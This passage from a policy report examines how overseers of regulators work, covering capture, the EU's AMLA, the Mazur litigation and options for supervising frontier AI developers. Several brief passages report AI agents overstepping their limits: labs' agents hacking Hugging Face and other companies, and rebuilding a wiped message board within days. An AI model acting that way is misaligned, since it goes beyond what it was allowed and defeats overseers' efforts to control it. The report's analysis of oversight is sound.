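An overseer that relies on the bodies it oversees for information can end up acting as if it were captured, even if nobody asks it for a favour. The Legal Services Board's ratings relied on what regulators reported about themselves. The European Commission had a similar problem when it checked whether countries had written a new anti-money-laundering directive into national law, which they were supposed to do by June 2017. Some countries overstated how much they had done, and some refused to supply tables showing which national rule matched which EU duty. One Commission official sometimes had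 to cover four to six countries, and the checks took 20 to 40 months in a sample of three countries.

Capture through government pressure is the hardest kind to prove, because ministers are entitled to appoint an overseer and set its budget. BaFin's reports to the finance ministry involve a frontline regulator. The closest case involving an overseer is the SEC's recent overhaul of the PCAOB's membership and budget, but outsiders cannot yet tell whether it affected the PCAOB's inspection results.

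### The EU's new authority

After the Danske vote, the EU took anti-money-laundering work away from the EBA and gave it to a new body in Frankfurt, the Authority for Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism (AMLA). AMLA will directly supervise about 40 of the riskiest financial firms and oversee the national supervisors, who will remain responsible for the rest.

The founding law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council establishing the Authority* (2024), gives AMLA several powers over a supervisor that fails:

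| Problem | What AMLA can do | If the supervisor does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervision in general | Assess every financial supervisor at least once every seven years and recommend changes | No penalty; the supervisor must "make every effort" |
| Serious breaches at one firm | Tell the supervisor to investigate, consider sanctions or order the firm to comply | AMLA can ask the Commission to let it take over the firm for up to three years, renewable once |
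| Failures that affect many firms | Investigate, and recommend a remedy within six months | The Commission can issue a formal opinion that the supervisor must follow |
| A weak supervisor of lawyers, accountants or other non-financial businesses | Investigate and recommend a remedy | AMLA warns the supervisor's counterparts in other countries |

AMLA's strongest power is to take over the supervision of a firm. A supervisor has ten working days to say what it is doing about AMLA's request. If it does nothing and AMLA asks to take over, the Commission has a month to decide. If the Commission agrees, AMLA takes charge on the tenth working day after the Commission notifies it. The process could take about two months. Because AMLA takes over the supervision itself, it doesn't have to find a replacement supervisor, which was a problem for OPBAS.

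The assessments look weaker because the EU has largely given up embarrassment, which is often an overseer's most effective sanction. The published version of a report cannot name the supervisor, and AMLA needs the supervisor's consent to publish even a summary of its individual recommendations.

AMLA's structure addresses the Danske problem more directly. The heads of national supervisors sit on a General Board, which can comment on the assessments, but a separate Executive Board of a chair and five full-time members makes the decisions about individual supervisors. Those six people would decide a case like Danske. This is close to what Berès had wanted.

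The national supervisors keep some influence over the six. The General Board picks the five full-time members from the Commission's shortlist, but the Parliament must approve them and the Council appoints them. Near the end of a member's four-year term, the General Board or a committee drawn from it assesses her performance and can propose a second term. A member who wants to stay therefore has a reason not to upset the national supervisors she oversees. A single, longer term would remove that reason, but good members would leave sooner.

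Former Executive Board members must also wait 18 months before working for a firm that AMLA supervises directly. The rule covers other employers only if the job could conflict with AMLA's interests.

AMLA has mostly been writing rules so far. By autumn 2026 it had finalised three sets of technical standards. These include detailed requirements for checking customers, which national supervisors advised on (AMLA, *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624*, 2026). On 21 October it signed a cooperation arrangement with OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office (OLAF, 2026). The new EU rulebook applies from 10 July 2027 (International Banker, *One Rulebook, One Supervisor*, 2026), and direct supervision starts in 2028 (Vaterland, *EU intensiviert Kampf gegen Geldwäsche*). There is no evidence yet on whether AMLA will be tougher on a national supervisor than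 the EBA was.

### A distant overseer or a single target?

James Madison argued in 1787 that a large republic is harder for a faction to control than a small one because the faction faces more rivals in it. By the same reasoning, a distant overseer should be harder to capture than a local regulator. A company that employs a tenth of a town, for example, has more influence there than in the national capital.

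Some evidence suggests that a second tier can reduce capture. American federal examiners gave banks lower ratings than state examiners did, and the gap grew with local unemployment. In Benjamin Olken's 2007 trial in 608 Indonesian villages, guaranteeing an audit by the central government reduced missing spending on road projects by about eight percentage points. Inviting more villagers to meetings about the projects had little effect on average. But in the audited villages, officials' relatives got more of the paid work on the roads, so some of the corruption had moved to where the auditors were less likely to object.

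Distance also depends on professional ties. The EBA was far from Tallinn, but its board members were colleagues of the Estonian regulator. Its staff had weaker ties to the regulator, and it was the staff who wanted to find a breach.

The opposing worry is that an industry needs to capture only one overseer instead of 27 national regulators. Suppose that each national regulator has a 20 per cent chance of being captured, the overseer has a 10 per cent chance, and an honest overseer corrects every captured regulator. If these chances are independent, the chance that a given country has a captured regulator that goes uncorrected is only 2 per cent (0.2 × 0.1). But these failures happen together, because when the overseer is captured, nobody corrects any of the captured regulators, of which there are about five on average.

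That is still no worse than having no overseer, but the average gain shrinks if the same firms lobby both tiers, as large AI companies would. If half of the captured regulators have a captured overseer above them, the figure rises from 2 per cent to 10.

A captured overseer can do harm if it can overrule strict regulators. In 2004 the US agency that supervises national banks declared that many state laws against predatory mortgage lending did not apply to those banks, so states could not simply enforce their own stricter rules against them. The agency's share of the blame for the 2008 crisis is disputed, because much of the worst lending came from companies it did not supervise. The EU's AI Act creates a similar possibility, because the Commission can decide that a national authority was wrong to restrict an AI system and require it to withdraw the order. AI companies would have good reason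 to concentrate their lobbying on the Commission.

One way to limit the damage from a captured overseer is to let it make decisions stricter but not more lenient. Britain's Professional Standards Authority can appeal disciplinary decisions that are too lenient, but not those that are too harsh, so if it were captured it could do little more than fail to appeal. An overseer of AI regulators could likewise be allowed to reopen approvals but not to lift bans. A vendor that thought a ban unfair would have to go to court, which would be slower and more expensive, and some useful tools would reach patients later.

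## Does a second tier make regulators work together?

Even honest and skilled regulators can fail people when a problem involves more than one of them. An overseer of several regulators seems well placed to prevent such failures, though its powers help with some much more than others.

| Failure | Documented case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A gap that no regulator covers | London Capital & Finance, 2019 | A regulated firm sold investors a product that was largely unregulated |
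| Overlapping demands | Applications to the Legal Services Board (LSB) to change rules | Several LSB teams sent regulators overlapping questions |
| Conflicting guidance | The *Mazur* litigation, 2025–26 | Legal regulators disagreed about who may run a court case |
| Information that one regulator held and another needed | Mid Staffordshire hospital trust, 2008 | One regulator promoted a trust while another was looking into its death rates |

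The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had authorised London Capital & Finance, and this reassured investors. But issuing the firm's main product, a high-interest "mini-bond", was not a regulated activity. More than 11,000 people had invested about £237 million by the time the firm collapsed in January 2019. This gap in regulation only partly explains what happened, because the FCA did have powers over the firm's advertising, and an official investigation criticised the FCA for not looking at the business as a whole.

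An overseer can point out a gap in regulation, but usually only Parliament can extend a regulator's remit to fill it. The LSB's authority also covers only legal services. When the FCA began a study of claims management companies, which find clients for compensation claims, the LSB sent it informal feedback about gaps in the regulation of those companies, but the FCA can ignore that feedback (Orpin, 2026, *CEO's Progress Report* to the LSB's board).

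The LSB's work shows how a second tier can add to the demands on regulators. Some regulators told Richard Lloyd's review of the LSB that when they applied to change a rule, several LSB teams reviewed the application and sent overlapping queries. Many had also begun to write equality guidance for their own professions when the LSB published a policy statement on the same subject.

In February 2008, the regulator Monitor granted the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust greater independence. The Healthcare Commission, which inspected the quality of care, was already looking into the trust's high death rates and announced a full investigation the following month. A public inquiry criticised the poor communication between the two regulators in its 2013 report. By then Parliament had passed an Act, in 2012, requiring Monitor and the Healthcare Commission's successor to cooperate. A legal duty like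 this is much cheaper than a new overseer. It works best when a regulator knows that it has something another regulator needs.

### Who may conduct litigation?

The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six legal activities for people who are authorised or exempt. One is the conduct of litigation, which includes starting a court case and taking the formal steps to pursue it. Anyone else who does this commits a crime. Many law firms nevertheless gave much of this work to unauthorised staff supervised by a solicitor.

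Taylor Wessing's *Who can do what in litigation* (2026) explains that the dispute began when the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys tried to recover unpaid fees from two former clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart, through another firm, Goldsmith Bowers. Peter Middleton, who signed the details of the claim, had no practising certificate, and the clients argued that he was conducting litigation unlawfully.

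On 16 September 2025 the High Court held that an unauthorised person could not conduct litigation, even under supervision, but could assist a solicitor who did. According to Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment*, this meant that routine delegation in law firms might be criminal. On 31 March 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling and held that unauthorised staff may conduct litigation if they are adequately supervised.

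The regulators had disagreed about this for years. The main bodies involved were the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) and CILEx Regulation, which regulates chartered legal executives, lawyers who often work alongside solicitors in the same firms. Legal Futures' *LSB catalogues missed opportunities to avoid Mazur* sets out what the LSB later found:

- **2011 to 2013.** The LSB approved changes to several regulators' rules, although the rules took different approaches to supervised litigation.
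- **2017.** The SRA published research on personal injury firms that included examples of unauthorised staff conducting litigation under supervision. It did not ask whether they were breaking the law.
- **2022.** CILEx Regulation told the SRA that it thought supervised litigation was lawful. The SRA disagreed and said so in its guidance, without going back to its 2017 research. CILEx Regulation did not contest the reply, and nobody took the disagreement to the LSB.
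- **2023.** CILEx Regulation drafted guidance that adopted the SRA's position but never published it. Other guidance that it did publish that year said that legal executives could "assist in the conduct of litigation" under supervision.

The SRA was also inconsistent. According to the Law Gazette, it first told someone involved in *Mazur* that they could conduct litigation, then took the opposite position in court.

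The Court of Appeal's reading was close to the one CILEx Regulation had put forward in 2022. If the regulators had settled their disagreement that year by deferring to the SRA, which regulates far more lawyers, their guidance would have been consistent but wrong. An overseer that measures only consistency would have counted this as a success. The regulators would have done better to get independent legal advice or ask a court to settle the point before firms had to reorganise their staff.

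### What the LSB did after the judgments

The LSB met the regulators and professional bodies on 9 October 2025, according to Civil Litigation Brief's *Mazur Matters 16* (2025). Four days later it announced a review of the guidance they had given. It also granted an application from CILEx Regulation that made it easier for legal executives to qualify to conduct litigation independently, and more than 1,000 have since qualified. Granting the application was probably the LSB's most useful step, since it didn't wait for the appeal to help people whose work the High Court had put in doubt.

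The Legal Services Board (LSB) intervened in the appeal and held back its final report until the court had ruled. In the report, published on 27 July 2026, the LSB found that the regulators had not engaged with one another enough in 2022. Several had judged that few of their members were breaking the law, but they knew little about how firms supervised unauthorised staff. The LSB acknowledged in *Regulators strengthen conduct of litigation guidance* that some people had lost their jobs, retired early or faced demotion after the High Court ruling.

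The LSB told regulators to collect better data, explain what adequate supervision involves and share draft guidance with one another before publishing it. If they cannot resolve an inconsistency, they should now refer it to the LSB. The LSB decided against enforcement because it considered the errors too minor.

Jennifer Coupland, chief executive of CILEX, the legal executives' professional body, accepted the findings about CILEX but said the LSB had not properly acknowledged its own failings. Legal Futures' *Mazur review* reports that she said the LSB had "multiple opportunities" to intervene. CILEX was also defending its own record, but the approvals of 2011 to 2013 support her view. Regulators had sent the different wordings to the LSB for approval, so it did not need an inspection to discover them.

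Five regulators and the Law Society have each issued new guidance since the appeal. Legal Futures asked the LSB why it had not coordinated a single document. The LSB answered that it oversees regulators and does not regulate lawyers, and that each regulator knows its own profession best. That is a fair account of its legal role. But a solicitor and a legal executive in the same office may be working on the same case, and it is hard to see why they need separate explanations of what supervision means. The LSB found that the new guidance was much more consistent than before but could still be clearer.

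The LSB has since started looking for similar problems before they reach a court. On 13 November 2026 it announced a review of current guidance on the other five reserved activities, which include conveyancing and probate, according to Legal Futures' *LSB launches review to avoid another Mazur crisis* (2026). It expects to report in January. Comparing published documents takes little work, and only the overseer has a clear reason to do it for the whole sector, but the review will not show whether firms follow the guidance.

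### Can one body judge regulators and bring them together?

Some people told Lloyd that the LSB could have shown more leadership before *Mazur* by getting the regulators to talk to each other. Lloyd's review treats this "convening" as a different job from oversight, and compares oversight to internal audit. It says that the two jobs need different skills, behaviour and culture, and that a small organisation can find it "challenging" to balance them. It criticises the LSB on both, saying that the performance assessments missed how serious the problems at the SRA were and that regulators often found meetings with the LSB procedural and of little use.

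Lloyd therefore recommended that the LSB separate the two roles by the end of 2026. The LSB has created a directorate for regulatory oversight, which should help. But separate teams still report to the same chief executive and board, so regulators may stay guarded.

The people Lloyd consulted still wanted the LSB to act as a convener. They thought somebody would have to create the role if it did not exist, and few believed the frontline regulators could perform it by themselves. Rose reported a similar view from CILEX's chair, Eileen Miller, even though CILEX had sharply criticised the LSB a few months earlier. Miller said the LSB was in "a unique position" to bring the sector together, but should stick to issues that only it could tackle.

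The LSB's main attempt to make the regulators work together is its new Chief Executives' Forum, where their heads meet. Lloyd welcomed the forum but warned that it could become a "talking shop" unless somebody took responsibility for each action it agreed. At the forum's meeting on 25 June 2026, the LSB briefed the regulators on how it would oversee them in future. The meeting was a convenient occasion for this, but Lloyd's report, published three weeks later, advised against mixing oversight with cooperation in this way.

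The roles may overlap again in the government's first AI Growth Lab, which will let companies test AI for legal services under the supervision of several regulators. The LSB will take part alongside the Information Commissioner's Office and two bodies that the LSB assesses, the SRA and the Council for Licensed Conveyancers. If a test goes badly, the LSB could have to judge decisions that it helped to make.

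### A forum without powers

Regulators can also coordinate as equals. In 2020 three British regulators founded the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety. The FCA joined the next year. The DRCF has no basis in statute, and its members take part voluntarily.

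Its most practical work on AI was a free advice service for businesses whose products fell under more than one regulator. Whittaker's *Cross-regulatory innovation support for AI* gives the results of the year-long pilot, which began in April 2024. The service received 30 applications, answered nine in full and gave partial help to 11. It also published eight anonymous case studies that other firms could use.

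Jones (2025), writing as the DRCF's chief executive, said in *Regulation isn't a roadblock* that the service had helped 20 young businesses to launch products quickly. That total includes the 11 that got only partial help. The government had announced about £2 million for the pilot, so if the DRCF spent all of it, the cost was around £100,000 per business, though the case studies may have helped many more firms. The figures come from the DRCF and do not compare these businesses with similar ones that received no advice, so they cannot show whether the service helped anyone launch sooner or more safely.

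In March 2026 the DRCF published a paper, informed by a public call for views, on AI agents, which can plan and act across several online services. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* summarises the paper's argument that an agent can trigger duties under data protection, competition, financial services and online safety law at the same time, and expose gaps that regulation by sector was not designed to handle. For 2026–27 the DRCF (2026) plans to research what consumers think of AI risks and review the measures that regulators use to manage them.

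The DRCF is good at noticing when its four member regulators have an interest in the same product, but it cannot make any of them change its guidance, open an investigation or hand a case to another member. It also cannot close gaps in the law or override legal limits on what information members may share. It has no authority over non-members, including the regulators for medicines and legal services.

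A forum of this kind would probably not have prevented the *Mazur* problem. The SRA and CILEx Regulation had already discussed their disagreement in 2022, but nobody had a duty to settle it, or at least to make sure a court did. A forum would have been more useful at Mid Staffordshire, where regular contact might have brought the inspectors' concerns to Monitor in time. Lord Holmes's proposed AI Authority would have had much the same limits as the DRCF.

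### Banks under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. A large eurozone bank that uses such a system already answers to the European Central Bank (ECB), which checks whether the bank's models predict losses well. The AI Act adds requirements on matters such as bias, human oversight and record-keeping. The two sets of requirements can conflict, because removing data that disadvantages one group may also make the model less accurate.

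Soon after legislators agreed on the Act, *Europe's new AI Act threatens supervisory 'chaos' for banks* reported fears of a turf war between the ECB and the new AI regulators, including the European Commission. The final Act partly addresses this by making the national financial supervisor the usual enforcer for AI that banks use in their financial services, though a country may choose another authority. Banks can also meet many of the Act's quality-management requirements by following the governance rules already in banking law. The July 2026 amendments kept AI in financial institutions outside the AI Office's new exclusive powers, so a direct clash between the Commission and the ECB now looks less likely.

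In November 2025 the European Banking Authority reported that it had found no significant contradictions between the AI Act and EU banking and payments law, though it expected banks to need some effort to combine the two. That is reassuring, but *Mazur* shows that regulators can read the same text differently for years. There has been little chance to see whether banking regulators will do so, because the July amendments postponed the main duties for credit-scoring systems to December 2027.

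National supervisors that enforce the AI Act must tell the ECB about anything they find that could matter to its work. The Act does not require the ECB to do the same for them. If the ECB accepts a bank's credit model that the national supervisor considers biased, no single overseer has the authority to settle the disagreement, and the bank may have to go to court.

### AI in British healthcare

In England, several regulators would share responsibility for the hospital triage tool. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates the tool as a medical device, and the Care Quality Commission inspects the hospital that uses it. The General Medical Council regulates the doctors who follow its rankings, and the Information Commissioner's Office covers the patient data. In a 2019 study, Oikonomou and colleagues counted more than 126 organisations with some regulatory influence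 on patient safety in the NHS, so the problem is not a shortage of regulators.

If the tool ranked elderly patients too low, the vendor might report an incident to the MHRA, while the Care Quality Commission might learn of families' complaints to the hospital. Each regulator could see a few unconnected cases and reasonably decide not to investigate.

In September 2025 the MHRA launched a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on a new regulatory framework. The commission brings together clinicians, patient representatives, regulators and technology companies. It took evidence until early February 2026 and planned to make its recommendations that year. The current rules date from 2002 and have let vendors certify much medical software themselves, so the commission has a lot to address before it reaches coordination between regulators.

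The commission is an advisory body, so it can recommend how the regulators should divide the work but cannot make the Care Quality Commission share complaints or change its inspections. Britain's existing second tier in health, the Professional Standards Authority, would not help much either, because it oversees the General Medical Council but has no authority over the MHRA, the Care Quality Commission or the Information Commissioner's Office. An overseer would need powers across health and data protection to require all four to share information about the triage tool, and no British oversight regulator has such powers.

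## Should AI governance audit regulators, firms or both?

Creating an overseer with powers across several sectors is only one of the ways a government could arrange the oversight of AI:

- An overseer could sit above the sectoral regulators. The health regulator would still deal with triage tools and the financial regulator with lending tools, and the overseer would check the work of both.
- A public supervisor could examine AI developers directly.
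- The regulators could coordinate as equals in a forum.
- A hybrid would divide the work. A supervisor would examine the few companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models, and an overseer would check the regulators of the many organisations that use AI.

### Are there regulators to oversee?

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied the rules in places that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan and Brazil. It counted 144 bodies with some role in governing general-purpose AI. Only nine were dedicated AI regulators, and five of those, all safety institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute, had no enforcement powers.

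An overseer of dedicated AI regulators would therefore have very little to do. Giving the existing institute some powers would usually be more useful than hiring people to assess it.

Forty-eight per cent of the 144 bodies, or about 69, have enforcement powers, and nearly all of these are older sectoral regulators that took on AI later. But these powers often don't extend to AI developers. A financial supervisor can act against a bank, but usually not against the company that built the bank's AI model. Britain has 12 binding provisions on general-purpose AI, all in two laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on a model's developer.

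Schwab and colleagues recorded bodies' legal powers, but not whether they have the staff or skill to use them. An overseer would be well placed to find out.

### How many firms are there?

Suppose eight companies develop frontier models, and a regulator has passed all eight when one should have failed. An overseer that re-checks two at random has a 25 per cent chance of picking that company. If its re-checks detect only half of all faults, its chance of finding the problem falls to 12.5 per cent. To be sure of picking the company, it would have to re-check all eight, which would make it a second direct supervisor. Risks this serious might justify the expense, but the overseer would save no money compared with direct supervision.

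Too many organisations use AI for one body to inspect them all. But a random sample of 50 of them can reveal quite a lot about a regulator's mistakes, so a second tier that audits regulators makes more sense.

The number of developers may not stay small. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, counts three to six American companies at the frontier but notes that advanced capabilities have become cheaper to reproduce. It suggests supervising the leading companies intensively and the rest more lightly.

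### Can the overseer get its own evidence?

An overseer can test a triage tool on invented patients, or a lending tool on invented applicants, without the regulator's help. It would still need hospital records to learn what happened to real patients.

Much of the important evidence about a frontier developer exists only inside the company. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 from the agents that hacked Hugging Face, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A regulator would have needed the same logs, and an overseer reading the regulator's notes on them would have had less direct evidence of what the agents did.

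Some evidence can bypass both the company's management and the regulator. Gao's article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes three channels for reporting to the EU's AI Office: complaints from the public, complaints from companies that build on somebody else's model, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, illustrated its proposals with a fictional developer called Unicorn AI. Every quarter, Unicorn reports how much of its AI research it has automated, and government examiners based at the company file their own estimate. If the two figures differ widely, either the company is misreporting or the examiners have missed something. Comparing the figures tests the examiners without a second tier of oversight, though they might share the company's errors if they rely on its data.

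### Are there enough experts for two tiers?

The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to supervise each of the eight largest bank holding companies. At that rate, supervising eight AI developers would take 120 to 160 people.

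The first tier is therefore already well short of engineers. A second tier above a frontier supervisor would probably recruit from the same small group of people and weaken the supervisor.

The shortage could be an argument for a second tier above sectoral regulators. If 19 regulators each hired five AI engineers, they would need 95. An overseer with 20 engineers could test tools across all 19 sectors and lend staff to regulators that had none, although it would then sometimes check its own work. An overseer that hired only generalists would be cheaper, but it would probably assess procedures, as the Legal Services Board did.

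### Can a yearly review keep up?

If a developer updates its model every two months, a yearly review covers one version in six. A fault that appears at a random time will exist for six months, on average, before the next review. Some problems develop much faster. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that after OpenAI rebuilt the service its agents had been using and wiped their message board, the agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting. Large banks send their supervisors some reports daily, and a supervisor of frontier AI developers would need similarly frequent reports.

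A yearly review is less of a problem when it covers a regulator, because a regulator's habits change more slowly than AI models do. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long they take to build a system and how much time is available to check it. An overseer could ask regulators for similar figures. If a health regulator takes nine months to re-test a tool whose underlying model changes every two months, the overseer can see the problem without understanding the model.

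| | Overseer of sectoral regulators | Direct supervision of developers | Coordination forum | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing powers | Many regulators have some, but few can reach developers | Most countries would need a new law | Members keep what they have | Needs a new law for developers |
| Number of firms | Suits thousands of users of AI | Suits a handful of developers | Inspects nobody | Suits both |
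| Independent evidence | Can test tools itself | Depends on access to the company | Only what members share | Good for tools, harder for developers |
| Experts | One team can serve many sectors | Probably over 100 | Very few | The most of any design |
| Speed | Too slow for models, adequate for regulators' habits | Fast, if access is continuous | Depends on meetings | Fast for developers, slower for uses |

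The hybrid fits the facts best except on staffing, because it has the greatest staffing needs. A forum would cost the least and could start immediately, but only because it would leave most of the work undone.

### One faulty update under each design

Suppose a developer releases a cheaper version of a general-purpose model, and the new version more often misses details near the end of a long document. A hospital's triage tool and a bank's lending tool both run on it. Although neither vendor has changed its own software, the triage tool now misses a symptom the nurse typed last, and the lending tool misses a second income on the final page of an application.

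The regulators may not hear about a failure at first. Schwab and colleagues point out that sectoral reporting duties usually keep the triggers of the older laws they came from, so a failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may not have to be reported. They also found no rule that requires anyone to combine reports from different companies, so nobody has the job of noticing that the hospital and the bank have the same problem.

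The times in this table are rough guesses, assuming yearly assessments, a quarterly forum, and a hybrid in which developers must announce updates and regulators must have affected tools re-tested within 30 days.

| Design | Who would probably see it | When | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer of sectoral regulators | The overseer, if it re-tests both tools | After about six months on average | Each regulator, in its own sector |
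| Direct supervision | The supervisor, if vendors or hospitals complain | Weeks or months | The supervisor, by ordering the developer to fix the model for everyone |
| Forum | The two regulators, if both have already noticed errors | At the next meeting after that | Each regulator, in its own sector |
| Hybrid | The sectoral regulators, with the overseer matching their results by model version | Within about a month | Regulators could suspend the tools, and the supervisor could order a fix |

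The direct supervisor has the best remedy but might be slow to learn that someone needs it. The faulty update could pass tests for all five dangers that Unicorn AI's safety framework covers: weapons capable of mass casualties, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation and AI that acts autonomously.

The hybrid's speed comes mostly from the duties to announce updates and re-test tools, which a government could add to any of the designs. With those duties, the health regulator could find the triage fault by itself. The overseer would make sure that the re-tests happened and would spot the common cause.

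The division of work between the EU's AI Office and national authorities already resembles the hybrid, but the connections between the two levels are weak. Under the amendments described by Orrick, the AI Office receives incident reports for the systems it supervises exclusively, which would include neither of these tools. The high-risk rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, do not start until August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, according to Gao.

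*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a two-layer early-warning system for risks that build up across several frontier companies at once, drawing on how central banks monitor the whole financial system. An overseer could play a similar role for AI tools. The paper also recognises that large companies could capture a body with such a wide view, or the state could misuse it. It suggests cooling-off periods for staff, limits on how the body uses data, and powers that expire unless legislators renew them.

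### The case for supervising developers directly

Peter Wills makes the fullest case for direct supervision in work for GovAI, a research organisation. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision as a combination of wide access to information and discretion to act on it. He takes bank supervision as his model and suggests roughly this process:

1. The law forbids certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepts supervision.
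2. The developer reports regularly on its activities, safety measures and test results.
3. Supervisors follow up anything that worries them by requesting documents and observing internal meetings. Bank supervisors can also interview staff at every level.
4. At first, the supervisors mainly spread good safety practices from one developer to the others.
5. If they find a serious risk, they can delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

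Wills argues that detailed rules would soon be out of date and that many of the worst risks are still speculative. Supervision lets a government learn about these risks before it decides how strict to be. It also covers unreleased models that a company uses internally, which outsiders cannot test.

His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, where the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and where supervision could succeed. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

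The Hugging Face intrusion supports the argument about access. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company's blog post. A supervisor with continuous access might have known earlier, though OpenAI's engineers had that access and still took about two months to understand what they had seen.

Other industries also provide some support. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, nearly all American. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where failures could be severe, checks were expensive, information was sensitive and a few firms dominated the market. Aircraft safety and cybersecurity at nuclear plants were the clearest examples. Private auditors did most of the auditing for radio devices, which are numerous and less dangerous.

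Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in the most sensitive tests of AI models, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could review company governance and security and run simpler tests, all under public oversight. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff.

But the study measured who does the auditing, not how well they do it. Aviation is one of its examples of heavy public involvement, yet the FAA certified the 737 MAX. The pattern shows that direct supervision of AI would be normal for a dangerous and concentrated industry, but not that it would work.

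The EU has only just begun to use its powers over model developers. The AI Office sent them its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was reporting the first test of the powers. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) says the Office was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, and that lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches.

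### What sectoral regulators do better

A frontier supervisor might discover that a model misses details in long documents but would not know how many missed heart attacks a second look by a nurse would prevent. The health regulator is much more likely to know that, and it can change what the hospital does. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) argues more generally that duties on model providers should not replace authority further down the chain, where somebody decides whether to use a model for a particular task.

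Sectoral regulators can also start with the laws they have. An article on Lawfare notes that many harmful uses of AI, such as impersonation and cyberattacks, are already illegal, and favours acting as close to the harm as possible where that works. Schwab and colleagues found that guidance from financial regulators is often influential even though it is not law, because a bank that ignores it can expect questions at its next meeting with its supervisor. Such guidance needs no new statute, but it reaches only firms that the supervisor already regulates.

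The third advantage is that power stays dispersed. A frontier supervisor would have wide discretion, work largely in secret and deal constantly with a few companies that could offer its staff much higher salaries. Wills accepts that this creates a risk of capture and of arbitrary decisions. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* acknowledges that capture is a worse problem under supervision than under other forms of regulation. It quotes Wills's remedies, which include moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, examining the same issue at several companies at once, and having another organisation oversee the supervisors.

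That last remedy is a second tier, but it need not be permanent. With one supervisor and eight developers, a permanent overseer would have too little to do. Instead, an outside team could repeat one or two of the supervisor's evaluations each year, or plant a known fault in a test model to see whether the supervisor finds it.

These are good reasons to leave triage and lending tools with sectoral regulators, but they are much less convincing for dangers that arise inside a developer, because no health or banking regulator is responsible for what happens during OpenAI's security tests. Much of the disagreement disappears when each side applies its argument only to the firms it concerns. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier laws should cover large developers as companies rather than particular models or uses, which leaves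 room for sectoral regulators. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, likewise recommends tailored rules for frontier AI to complement the regulation of its uses.

The British paper also warns that developers could leave a market of limited size if its rules were too burdensome. A country that hosts no frontier developer has less leverage over these companies than the United States or China does. Such a country might do better to begin with its sectoral regulators and a duty on vendors to disclose which model their tools use, and to share the work of supervising developers with other countries. The United States has more reason to begin with direct supervision.

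### Features worth copying

No overseer has combined all of these features, and the evidence for some of them is a single case.

- Read case files or re-test products, because the Legal Services Board's ratings missed what Carson McDowell found by reconstructing what the solicitors' regulator knew.
- Choose some cases at random and some for their risk, because the 42 risky files from the nursing regulator exposed mistakes but could not give an overall error rate.
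- Ask the regulator's staff in confidence, because an employee revealed 12 years of skipped checks on nurses that the Professional Standards Authority had not found.
- Attach a consequence to a failed re-check, because Gujarat's auditors became more honest under a package that tied pay to accuracy, while state bank examiners stayed lenient even though a federal examiner would follow them.
- Keep the sample secret until the files are safe, because KPMG revised audit papers after learning which ones inspectors would read.
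- Keep the overseen regulators out of decisions about one another, because the European Banking Authority's board threw out its own panel's draft findings on Danske Bank.
- Have sanctions that leave the regulator in place, because OPBAS could threaten to have professional bodies removed but never recommended it.
- Set deadlines for acting on a failure, because the solicitors' regulator received its formal directions about 20 months after Axiom Ince collapsed.
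- Give someone a duty to settle disagreements between regulators, because two legal regulators left theirs over supervised litigation unresolved until a court case disrupted people's jobs.
- Let the overseer reopen lenient decisions but not overturn strict ones, because the Professional Standards Authority has corrected weak penalties with only this power.
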